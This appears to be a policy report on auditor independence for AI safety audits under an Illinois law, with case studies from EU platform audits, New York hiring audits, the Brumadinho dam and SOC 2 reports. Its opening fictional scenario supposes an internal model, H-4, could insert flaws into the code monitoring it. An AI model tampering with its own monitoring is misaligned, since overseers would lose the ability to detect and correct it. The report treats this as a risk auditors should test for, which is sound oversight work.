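Halyard AI is a fictional developer with three released models and a fourth, H-4, which it uses only internally. Since March 2028, thousands of copies of H-4 have written most of Halyard's code, including code for the system that monitors H-4. If H-4 put a flaw into that system, Halyard's staff might not notice.

In its framework, Halyard promises to "assess the risks of extensive internal use" and to review the assessment every quarter. In March a manager rated the risk low in a two-page memo. Since then, Halyard has reviewed the memo on schedule without running any tests, and has sent the state the summaries the Act requires.

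The table shows two reports an auditor could write about that year. Both include the seven items the Illinois Act requires, and neither contains a false statement.

| Item | Formal report | Informative report |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Compliance | Halyard substantially complied with section 10. | Halyard complied in all material respects, except that we cannot say whether it managed the risks of using H-4 internally as its framework requires. |
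| (B) Deviations | Halyard published one model report two days late because of a website fault. It should prepare its web pages earlier. | Halyard published one model report two days late. It also refused us H-4's access records, which we considered necessary. It should test whether H-4 can tamper with its own monitoring. |
| (C) Internal controls | A chief safety officer reports to the chief executive and chairs a monthly committee. Halyard has written policies on testing, security and internal use. | The chief safety officer can delay a public release but cannot restrict H-4's internal use. Engineers told us that a person reviews about one in 50 of H-4's changes to the monitoring code. |
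| (D) Personnel | Six names. | The same six names, with each person's expertise and days worked. |
| (E) Conflicts | Staff declare their interests every year. None has a conflict. | The same, and our firm earned $400,000 from Halyard this year for security consulting. |
| (F) Method and information | We reviewed policies and records that Halyard supplied, and interviewed management. | We chose 150 of 2,100 test records at random, interviewed 12 engineers without their managers and re-ran eight tests on released models. We could not test H-4. |
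| (G) Signature | The lead auditor certifies the results. | The lead auditor certifies the results, with reasonable assurance on the released models and no assurance on the internal use of H-4. |

The auditor who wrote the formal report asked whether Halyard had assessed internal use, saw the memo and didn't look further. A reader of that report would not learn that H-4 exists. The informative report took more work and doesn't establish that H-4 is dangerous, but a legislator or insurer who read it would know what to ask Halyard next.

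Halyard could still remove the passages about H-4 before publication if it could show that they contained trade secrets or created security risks. The state would receive the same redacted copy as the public.

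## What happened when companies had to buy their own audits

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, but companies in other fields already have to buy audits of their own conduct. Four cases are publicly documented: online platforms in the European Union, hiring software in New York City, a mining dam in Brazil, and the security reports that technology companies show their customers.

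Only some of these failures involved auditor independence. In others, the audit covered too little, the auditor misjudged what it saw, or nobody made companies commission an audit or act on its findings.

### Online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to deal with risks such as illegal content and harm to children. Under article 37, each must pay for an independent audit every year. As in Illinois, the company chooses the auditor, receives the report first and publishes a version from which it may remove sensitive material.

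On paper, the European independence rules are stricter. An auditor may not sell the platform consulting on the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It may not audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten years, and its fee may not depend on the result. The European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), give the auditor access to the platform's staff, data and computer systems, and require reasonable assurance and a separate conclusion on each legal duty. The auditor must also attach its contract with the platform to the report.

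The platform still has a good deal of influence over the audit. The platform itself checks whether an auditor is independent enough to hire, and the auditor bases its criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, the final rules dropped any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria. An auditor who doubts a benchmark can pass the platform "with comments".

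In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) found that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The table combines figures on the first two rounds of audits from Compact's *From regulation to reality*, Compact (2026) and KPMG (2026).

| Result | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with a published audit | 19 | 21 |
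| Platforms with a negative overall opinion | 18 | 19 |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are not very informative, because a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that published one report late can get the same overall opinion as one that neglects child safety.

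Auditors mostly reached favourable conclusions on individual duties, and the share of negative ones nearly halved in the second year. Platforms may have fixed the problems that auditors found in the first year, or auditors may have become more lenient or tested less. KPMG, which compiled the percentages, is one of the auditors.

### Duties the auditors did not judge

Auditors gave no conclusion on some of the most important duties. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, advised that auditors should often decline to judge a duty if the Commission was already investigating the platform over it. In the first round of audits, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok therefore gave no conclusion on whether those platforms properly assessed and reduced the risks from their services. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel,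 2025) lists 14 provisions that EY left out of its Facebook audit.

The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. But auditors rarely have all the evidence, and EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds nothing in article 37 that allows an auditor to skip auditing a duty because a regulator is investigating it.

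In July 2026 the European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products on its site (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress's first auditor, KPMG, had given no conclusion on these duties because it had limited the scope of its own audit. AliExpress called the Commission's decision disproportionate (Jahangir, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, 2026).

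Where auditors did reach conclusions, they often relied on the platform's own reading of the law. Holznagel found that EY usually audited Facebook against the text of the DSA, plus the definition used by Facebook's owner, Meta, if it had one. EY had agreed in its contract not to give opinions on legal interpretation. The DSA requires Facebook to offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling them. Campaigners had complained that this feed did not stay switched on, but EY did not mention the problem. In its YouTube audit, EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems".

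EY's contract is public because the DSA requires auditors to publish it. Illinois has no such requirement, so a similar clause there could stay private.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares how auditors tested the same duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One duty bars platforms from showing profiling-based advertisements to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. At Meta, EY took this to mean users whose stated age made them minors. At YouTube, EY reported checking how the platform sorted minors from adults, but published no accuracy figures.

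TikTok's auditor, KPMG, was more candid and acknowledged that it could not get enough evidence that users' settings had properly changed their recommendations throughout the year. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones despite comparable difficulties. A candid auditor can therefore make its client look worse than a competitor with a less candid one. The researchers read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential parts may contain some of the missing tests.

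### X and its two auditors

X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting for its first audit. FTI did not follow the coalition's advice. In its report, published as X's *Independent Audit* (2024), FTI found that X had not assessed the risks from its service rigorously enough and that X's measures against them were ineffective. FTI also reported that X's compliance staff had struggled to assert their authority inside the company.

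Albert found that no other auditor in the first round reached a negative conclusion on these risk duties. An auditor paid by its client can evidently write a harsh report, though Holznagel notes that X may have complied less than other platforms.

FTI was too generous on another duty, the DSA's requirement that platforms keep a public, searchable archive of their advertisements. It concluded that X complied, although it thought the archive might be impractical to search and had tried and failed to use the archive's API, which lets researchers' software retrieve data.

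In its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission found that X had breached this duty. Users could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time, and X had deliberately delayed each report by 200 seconds. The Commission also cited a researcher who had collected advertisements shown to 151 people in France and found only 58% of a random sample of 250 in the archive.

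X cited the favourable audit conclusion in its defence. The Commission replied that it did not have to accept an audit "at face-value", and that FTI's own failed test of the API pointed to a breach. X blamed a bug that it said it had fixed in July 2024.

The weakness in FTI's conclusion more likely came from how it interpreted "searchable" and from its testing. A lack of access does not explain the conclusion, because FTI had enough evidence to doubt that X complied. Fear of offending X is also unconvincing, given how much else FTI criticised. The French researcher could check whether the archive was complete because he had a list of advertisements gathered independently of X. An AI auditor could similarly compare a developer's incident log with complaints from customers.

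The Commission fined X €120 million for this and two other breaches (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). One of the other two concerned the paid blue checkmark, which the Commission considered deceptive. FTI had come closer to the Commission's finding on this breach, reporting that X lacked sufficient controls against deceptive design.

By then X had refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the risk duties, citing the Commission's investigation, and had replaced FTI with BDO for the second round. BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, followed the group's guidance. Its *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covered 75 requirements. BDO reached positive conclusions on 51, some with comments. For another 14, nothing had happened during the year to test X's procedures, so BDO assessed only the design of those procedures. It gave no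 conclusion on the remaining ten, which the Commission was investigating. Those ten included every provision that the Commission found X had breached that December.

X received a negative overall opinion in both years, but for different reasons. FTI gave one because it had found breaches. BDO found no breaches in the provisions it could judge, but it could not judge the other ten. It said its opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

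X's reasons for changing auditors are not public, and BDO's approach was common in the industry. AliExpress was the only other one of the original 19 platforms to change auditors that year. Still, FTI lost the client after one critical report, and the risk of such a loss gives an auditor a financial reason to soften its findings. The DSA's rules on consulting, fees and maximum tenure did not prevent the change.

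### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions. Each year, they must have an independent auditor test the software for bias and must publish the results, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They must also tell candidates that they use the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

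The auditor calculates the rate at which the software selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as one capable of "objective and impartial judgment". They exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the software, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the software's vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. This definition is clearer than the Illinois Act's, which does not expressly stop a firm from auditing safety controls it designed. But the city still lets the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor.

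Few employers published an audit. Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates.

The employers whose reports were missing may still have complied with the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply, because it covers software only if its output replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview could conclude that it needs no audit. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance", since an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

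Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided they were exempt and published nothing.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, including auditors. Auditors found it very hard to get data from employers and vendors, and the interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, despite the city's definition. According to Pivot Point Security (2026), the law does not specify what an employer must do when an audit finds bias, so the audit may change little. The same source puts fines for breaking the law at $500 to $1,500 per violation.

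In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The review concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had looked at 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems (*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*).

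The department had received only two complaints in two years. Candidates often don't know that software has screened them, so the low number may not mean that few people were unhappy. Complaining was also difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, operators sent only three to the right place. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department also had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing.

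The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including training staff and starting more reviews on its own initiative. It could have found many of the problems without new powers, since the Comptroller's staff found them in the same documents.

Most of the trouble arose before an auditor started work, when employers decided whether they needed one, or afterwards, when the city failed to check. Little of this evidence concerns auditors who concealed bias to please a client. Under the Illinois law, a developer would find it harder to argue that it was exempt, because the duty depends mainly on its revenue and the computing used in training.

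### The Brumadinho dam

Brazil requires mining companies to file declarations from engineers that the dams holding their wet waste are stable. In September 2018, TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company hired by the mining company Vale, declared a dam near the town of Brumadinho stable. The dam burst four months later and killed about 270 people.

A dam's "safety factor" is its strength divided by the forces pushing it towards failure, so a dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of about 1.09 for a case in which the stored waste suddenly behaves like a liquid. A commonly recommended minimum was 1.3.

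Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* alleges that the engineers noticed the shortfall and switched to faulty calculation methods instead of refusing to sign. Lawyers for the victims similarly claim that TÜV SÜD made "market adjustments" that lowered its safety standards, according to Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021).

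Experts disagreed about the right method in 2016, before TÜV SÜD arrived. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *O rompimento da barragem de Brumadinho* reports that one method would have shown an imminent risk of failure, while another indicated that the dam was stable. The dam was certified on the favourable result. Such a disagreement leaves room for bias towards the client.

In a May 2018 email that became public after the collapse, a TÜV SÜD engineer told colleagues that the dam would probably not meet the required factor, so strictly speaking they could not sign. He expected Vale to press them to say whether they would sign anyway. The email doesn't show why the firm eventually signed, but the lawsuits and press reports allege that it was afraid of losing Vale's business.

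An auditor had reported drainage problems at the dam in 2003, and in 2010 had recommended a study of whether the waste could liquefy. Nobody made the operator answer this serious question promptly. The study took place only in 2014 and used data from 2005, although the dam had been enlarged twice since then.

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. Its chief executive, Axel Stepken, argued in Insurance Journal's *German Firm Quits Safety Inspection Business Following Brazilian Dam Collapse* (2019) that Vale, as the operator, was responsible for safety, and that nobody yet knew why the dam had failed or what had happened there after September 2018. The firm's September 2018 report had warned against using heavy equipment on the dam.

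Later expert studies found that the waste had liquefied but have differed on what triggered it. The warning about heavy equipment counts in TÜV SÜD's favour, but it also suggests that the dam had little safety margin, which a reader would not have guessed from the word "stable". The operator's responsibility for safety is a weaker defence of the declaration, because an outside check is meant to catch the operator's mistakes.

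More than seven years after the collapse, the main cases were still undecided. Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais charged two companies and 16 people in February 2020, but courts argued for years over which had jurisdiction, according to ECCHR (2026). Hearings began in February 2026 and will continue until May 2027. The judge may then send the case to a jury. Agência Brasil (2026) counts 15 people who could face trial, 11 formerly at Vale and four from TÜV SÜD.

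In Germany, about 1,400 claimants are seeking roughly €600 million from TÜV SÜD, according to *Brumadinho case moves forward* by Pogust Goodhead, the law firm representing them. After three days of hearings in May 2026, the Munich court planned to hear more technical experts and witnesses, according to the firm's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). Munich prosecutors expected to finish a separate criminal investigation by early 2027.

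This conclusion was shown to be wrong unusually quickly and visibly, but the courts have still not decided whether the auditor is liable.

### SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

No law requires most technology companies to have a SOC 2 report, but business customers often demand one before they buy. An accounting firm examines a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy, and for a "Type II" report it tests how they worked over several months. The company being examined arranges and pays for the report that its customers rely on.

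Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits. Customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included a SOC 2 Type II report, far less than traditional auditors charge, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*.

In March 2026 the anonymous writer DeepDelver accused the company Delve of faking its customers' compliance (*Delve*, 2026). According to the allegations summarised in IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve's system produced audit conclusions before the period under examination had ended and marked controls as effective when evidence was missing. Development Corporate reports a further allegation that 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical text, including the same grammatical errors.

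Delve denies the accusations. It says that it does not issue audit reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company says that the material it was accused of filling in for customers consisted of standard templates, which also explain the similarities between reports.

The repeated text is fairly weak evidence on its own, because auditors use templates and a copied paragraph doesn't show that nobody tested the controls. The claim about timing is more serious, because an auditor cannot know in March how well a control will work in May. Investigators could test this claim by comparing the dates of the drafts with the periods the reports cover.

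Several customers, including the AI company Lovable, announced they were moving to competitors, and Delve left the startup programme Y Combinator. These events show that the accusations damaged Delve's business, but not that the accusations are true. Workplace Privacy Report, a law firm's blog, said the claims were disputed and the situation was still unfolding.

Delve's defence also leaves the auditors' independence in question. A small software company may buy one audit a year, but a platform that sells audits as part of a package can bring an auditor hundreds of clients. The auditor then has more reason to please the platform than to please any single company it examines. A rule against financial ties between the auditor and the audited company would not cover the auditor's ties to the platform.

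Customers had demanded the reports, so they had reason to care whether the audits were genuine. But companies usually share SOC 2 reports in confidence, and a customer who saw only one or two would have had little chance of noticing that hundreds were nearly identical. The accusations came from a whistleblower with leaked documents. In Illinois, developers will have to publish at least a redacted copy of each audit report, which will let outsiders compare them.

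## Rules that guard independence and how well they work

Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, and accountants and lawmakers have spent decades writing rules to limit the resulting bias. Researchers have studied several of these rules, but almost entirely in financial auditing.

### Five threats to independence

In its code of ethics for accountants, IESBA (2025) divides the pressures on an auditor's judgement into five "threats". Each could arise in an AI safety audit:

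- Self-interest: the auditor has something to gain or lose. A lead auditor might own shares in the developer, or her firm might need next year's fee.
- Self-review: the auditor has to judge its own earlier work. A firm might design a developer's system for monitoring AI agents and later assess whether it works.
- Advocacy: the auditor promotes the client's position so far that it loses its objectivity. A firm might tell legislators that a developer's safety framework is sound and then audit the developer against it.
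- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic. After six years with the same safety team, an auditor might accept explanations that a newcomer would check.
- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. A developer might hint that it will change auditors if a finding stays in the report.

One circumstance can create several threats to independence. An engineer who leaves a developer to audit it might still own its stock, have written some of the tests under review, and be friends with the people who run them.

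An accountant who identifies a threat has to ask whether a reasonable and informed outsider would probably find it acceptable. If not, the accountant must remove its cause, add a safeguard such as a review by an uninvolved colleague, or give up the work.

IESBA acknowledges that a fee negotiated with and paid by the client creates a self-interest threat and may create an intimidation threat. It still permits this arrangement in its code, noting that users of company accounts generally accept it. Most independence rules therefore reduce the threat but leave it in place, whereas assigning auditors at random would remove part of it.

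The strictest rules, including most of the numerical limits, cover financial audits of "public interest entities" such as listed companies and banks. A separate part of the code covers most other assurance work, and an accounting firm's AI safety audit would normally fall under that part (IESBA, 2026). IESBA's *Overview of Code 2025 Volume 1* (2025) shows that this part covers many of the same subjects, including consulting, long relationships and jobs with the client. A legislature could copy the limits on financial audits for AI safety audits, but they do not apply automatically.

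### Bans on financial interests

Accountants' ethics rules generally bar an audit firm, audit team members and their close families from owning shares in the client. These rules go further than the Illinois ban, which does not clearly cover individual auditors.

Researchers can't easily measure how the ban on auditors investing in their clients affects audit quality, because few financial audits are done without it. There is better evidence on whether auditors obey it. In January 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a review of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The firm's partners and staff had reported 8,064 breaches of independence rules, and nearly half of the partners had reported at least one. The breaches suggest that a firm needs to keep a register of its auditors' investments and check it, though they don't show that any audit was wrong.

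### Limits on consulting

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act bars auditors of listed companies from selling them services such as bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial information systems. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* adds that a firm loses its independence if it pays an audit partner for selling the client other services.

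The European Union bans a similar list of services and caps the fees for the rest. Once an auditor has sold a client permitted services for three years in a row, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of its average audit fee over those years. An auditor that earned an average of €1 million a year for the audit could charge up to €700,000 for other work. Services required by law don't count, and national authorities can waive the cap for up to two years. In *Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014* (2026), Poland's audit regulator describes the ban and the cap as parts of one system, since the banned services remain banned however little they cost.

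A cap on consulting fees reduces the financial pressure on an auditor but doesn't remove it. In the invented example of an auditor deciding whether to soften a finding, an auditor with $2 million a year in consulting profit would earn more by reporting the finding only if the chance of exposure was above 31%. If audit and consulting had the same profit margin, a 70% cap would limit the consulting profit to $0.63 million and lower that threshold to about 16%, which is still above the 10% for an auditor with no consulting work.

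It is less clear whether consulting makes audits worse in practice. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz examined American companies that had to correct their accounts in the years before the Sarbanes-Oxley ban. They found no significant link between corrections and the fees auditors earned for designing financial systems or doing internal audit work. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditors made fewer corrections, though some unclassified services were associated with more corrections.

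An auditor may learn something useful while consulting, which could explain the result for tax services. Corrections are an imperfect measure, because a lenient auditor may never make the client correct an error. The study weakens the case for banning all consulting, but readers would still have good reason to doubt a firm that audits controls it designed.

A ban on consulting can still allow an auditor to give advice. IESBA lets auditors recommend improvements to controls on matters that arise during the audit, provided they don't take over management's decisions. An AI auditor could therefore recommend better monitoring, as the Illinois Act expects, but could not both design the new monitoring system and assess it the following year.

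### Limits on fee dependence

IESBA's best-known numerical test applies when an auditor receives more than 15% of its total fees from one public interest entity. After two consecutive years above that level, the firm must consider whether having an outside accountant review its work before it signs the second year's opinion would reduce the threat to its independence to an acceptable level. If so, it must use such a review. After five years, the firm must normally resign, according to IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code*.

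The firm can stay longer if there is a compelling public-interest reason, such as a lack of other firms able to do the audit. A regulator or professional body has to agree, and an outside accountant must review each later audit before the firm signs. If the client is not a public interest entity, the firm considers an outside review when the client accounts for 30% of its fees over five consecutive years.

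The European Union also sets the threshold at 15%, but applies it over three years. An auditor above the threshold must tell the client's audit committee, the board members who oversee the audit, and discuss possible safeguards with them. If the fees stay above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue for up to two more years.

A client can also gain influence over its auditor by paying late. IESBA warns that a large unpaid fee can amount to a loan from the auditor to the client. An audit firm waiting for several million dollars from a developer might be reluctant to offend that developer, even if it provides a modest share of the firm's income.

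The 15% line is a convention, and there is little direct evidence that it works better than 10% or 25%. *Does Size Matter?* found that auditors treated larger clients more strictly, apparently to protect their reputations. This suggests that valuable clients don't always get lenient audits, but a firm with several large clients is in a safer position than a small AI consultancy that would close if it lost one.

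### Rotation of partners and firms

Under the American rules, the lead audit partner and the partner who reviews the lead's work must leave the client after five years, and some other partners after seven. The firm may stay indefinitely. The European Union also limits the firm's tenure, normally to ten years, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. Member states can allow extensions, for example after a public tender. CEAOB's *Duration of the audit engagement* (2019), guidance from Europe's audit regulators, says the limit is a response to the familiarity threat.

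When a partner rotates off an audit, IESBA bars them from reviewing it, advising the audit team or the client on technical matters that affect it, or managing the firm's relationship with the client. Otherwise, a former lead auditor could stay close to the client's executives while a junior colleague signed the report.

Changing the partner brings in someone less attached to past conclusions but leaves the firm's financial interest intact. Changing the firm after a fixed term reduces that interest too, because the firm has less future audit profit to lose as the term runs out. In the final year it has almost none, though it may still hope to sell consulting afterwards. However, each new firm has to learn how the client works.

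New auditors know less about a client, and that disadvantage may be serious. Carcello and Nagy's *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely during an American auditor's first three years with a client, and found no sign that fraud became more likely after a long relationship. New auditors may miss more fraud, but companies with something to hide may also change auditors more often.

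The evidence on rotating partners is more encouraging. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang used Chinese records of the corrections auditors required before companies published their accounts. Auditors required more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. The departing partner may have expected a successor to find any mistakes.

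Partner rotation therefore looks like a better rule than firm rotation for the first years of AI auditing. The firm would keep what it had learned about a developer's systems, and there may be few qualified firms to rotate among. A ten-year limit on firms would also not take effect until 2038 if the first Illinois audits begin in 2028. The study of factory audits gives some support to changing the people who do the work, because it found slightly fewer reported violations when a team included a returning auditor. Partner rotation would not help when the auditor is a one-person consultancy.

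### Cooling-off periods

An auditor who hopes to work for a client may avoid upsetting it, and one who has moved there knows how former colleagues plan their tests. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore requires a one-year wait before members of an audit team take certain senior jobs at the client. The SEC applies this rule to the lead and reviewing partners and to anyone else who spent more than ten hours on the audit. The rule covers jobs with influence over the client's financial reporting, including board seats.

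If an auditor takes one of these jobs with a client too early, the audit firm loses its independence and cannot do the client's next audit. The SEC counts whole audit cycles, so the wait can last much longer than a year. In the SEC's example, an auditor who last worked for a client on March 24, 2003 could not take one of these jobs until March 11, 2005.

In *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (2004), Menon and Williams found that companies with former audit partners among their officers or directors made larger unexplained adjustments to their profits. This supports the concern about such moves, but companies that hire former auditors may differ in other ways. The study also does not show that a one-year wait solves the problem.

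For AI audits, an equivalent rule could cover jobs that control safety tests, release decisions or reports to regulators. It would also need to cover people who move from a developer to an auditor, because a former safety engineer might have to audit tests that she designed.

### Audit committees

In listed American companies, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. This takes the decision to dismiss the auditor away from the managers whose work it judges. The committee must also approve in advance any other services the auditor provides.

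*Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports* (Carcello and Neal, 2003) examines companies whose auditors had just warned for the first time that the company might not survive. Companies with more independent members on their audit committees were less likely to dismiss the auditor afterwards. An independent committee may therefore reduce an auditor's risk of losing a client after an unwelcome finding. But companies with independent committees may also be better run in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

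A committee still depends on what the auditor tells it. Ernst & Young, for example, did not tell Lehman's committee about Matthew Lee's $50 billion claim. The directors also serve the company, whose interests can differ from those of people an unsafe model might harm.

Auditors under the White House accord would have more protection if the board committee that receives their reports also hired them, and if dismissing them required the committee's approval and a published reason. The Illinois Act gives board committees no role in the audit.

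### Signatures and second reviews

Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings puts their personal reputations at stake. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that this requirement improved financial audits. Carcello and Li studied a British signature requirement in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013). After it took effect, companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits, and auditors issued qualified reports more often. Audit fees also rose. The change coincided with the financial crisis, which may have made auditors more careful anyway.

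The United States now requires audit firms to name the lead partner in a regulatory filing, but the partner doesn't have to sign the audit report personally. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2019) found no robust evidence that the naming rule improved audits. Signing may make partners feel more responsible than being named does, but the studies of signing and of naming covered different countries and periods, so comparing them can't settle this.

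Illinois requires a personnel list and the lead auditor's signature. These are inexpensive safeguards, and readers will be able to see whether the same person signs for several years. The Act does not expressly require a second auditor to review the draft. In the EU, an auditor who did not work on the engagement must consider whether the lead auditor "could reasonably have come to" the conclusions. In an AI audit, such a reviewer might ask why a missed biological-weapons test was described as an "opportunity for improvement".

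### Disclosure and how it can backfire

EU audit reports must state who appointed the auditor and how long the firm has served. The auditor must also declare that it provided no banned services and list any other services that the company has not disclosed. IESBA requires auditors of public interest entities to publish their audit and other fees if the client does not.

Desai recommends that assessors disclose commercial relationships before they start work. A board committee could then choose another firm. If a conflict is disclosed only in the final report, readers can only decide how much to distrust the report.

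Readers may not be skeptical enough of a report by an auditor with a conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore studied this problem in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by having people guess the value of coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but received advice from someone who had examined it closely. In one version, advisers earned more when the guesser's estimate was high, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

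When the researchers told the guessers about this incentive, the advisers exaggerated more. Their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, while the jars held about $18 on average. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough, and guessed less accurately than when they did not know about the conflict. The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, or may have expected them to discount the advice.

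Unlike the advisers, professional auditors face lawsuits and have reputations to protect, so disclosure may work better for audits. Disclosure is also more useful to readers who can act on it. An insurer could refuse to rely on an auditor that earns more from consulting for a developer than from auditing it, but a member of the public who reads that the lead auditor holds stock cannot tell how much less to trust the conclusion. A ban is therefore safer for serious conflicts that firms can easily avoid, while disclosure suits smaller ones.

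### Certification bodies and ISO/IEC 42001

Organisations that certify companies' management systems follow different impartiality rules, set out in the international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1. The standard treats the client's payment as a potential threat to impartiality and requires the certifier to keep identifying and managing such risks. A certifier may not offer consulting on management systems. If it has carried out a client's internal audits, it must wait two years before certifying that client's system. People who have consulted for a client must normally wait two years before taking part in its audit.

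Someone who did not carry out the audit must decide whether to grant the certificate. This gives the certifier a chance to catch an auditor who has become too friendly with the client, although both people still work for an organisation that the client pays.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, so that standard's impartiality rules also apply. IEC (2025) says the new standard aims to help certifiers demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability.

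These organisations certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. To earn the certificate, a developer must have a working system of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews within a stated scope. The certificate does not show that a particular model is safe, that the developer's risk thresholds are strict enough, or that it kept every promise in its frontier AI framework. A developer could get one for the division that sells its business software and exclude its research models.

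The certificate can still be useful evidence, because a developer with no regular process for assessing risks is unlikely to manage them well. But it could not replace the Illinois audit, which must cover the specific duties in section 10.

### Rules for assurers who are not accountants

Most of these safeguards bind accountants through their profession or through laws on financial audits, but an AI safety auditor need not be an accountant. *A new frontier*, in the Journal of Accountancy, argues that accountants are well placed to do this work because they have licences, independence rules and established standards. The magazine's publisher represents accountants who could sell such services, but the rules the article cites do already exist.

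Companies' sustainability reports raised a similar problem, because engineers and environmental consultants also check figures such as greenhouse gas emissions. IESBA staff explain in the *IESSA Basis for Conclusions* (2025) that investors, customers, employees and governments need to be able to trust this information because they increasingly rely on it. IESBA voted 16 to 1 to approve ethics and independence standards for the people who check it. The PIOB, which oversees IESBA in the public interest, had certified the standards by early 2025.

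IESBA wrote the standards for all sustainability assurers, whether or not they are accountants. The standards use the same five threats. IESBA's *Proporcionalidad de la IESSA* (2025) explains how assurers can adapt the standards to different circumstances and defines who the client is. If the client is a publicly traded company, the definition also covers its related entities. A similar definition could settle how the Illinois ban on financial interests applies to a developer's affiliates.

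IESBA's code binds an engineering firm only if a government or regulator requires it or the firm adopts it, perhaps because its clients or the assurance standard it uses require equivalent ethics rules. The standards generally apply to reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so they have no track record yet. But they show that lawmakers can get detailed independence rules without restricting AI audits to accountants. Illinois could keep its auditor market open and require every auditor to follow a named independence code. Accountants would then lose part of the advantage that the *Journal of Accountancy* describes.

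### Safeguards for a market with few clients

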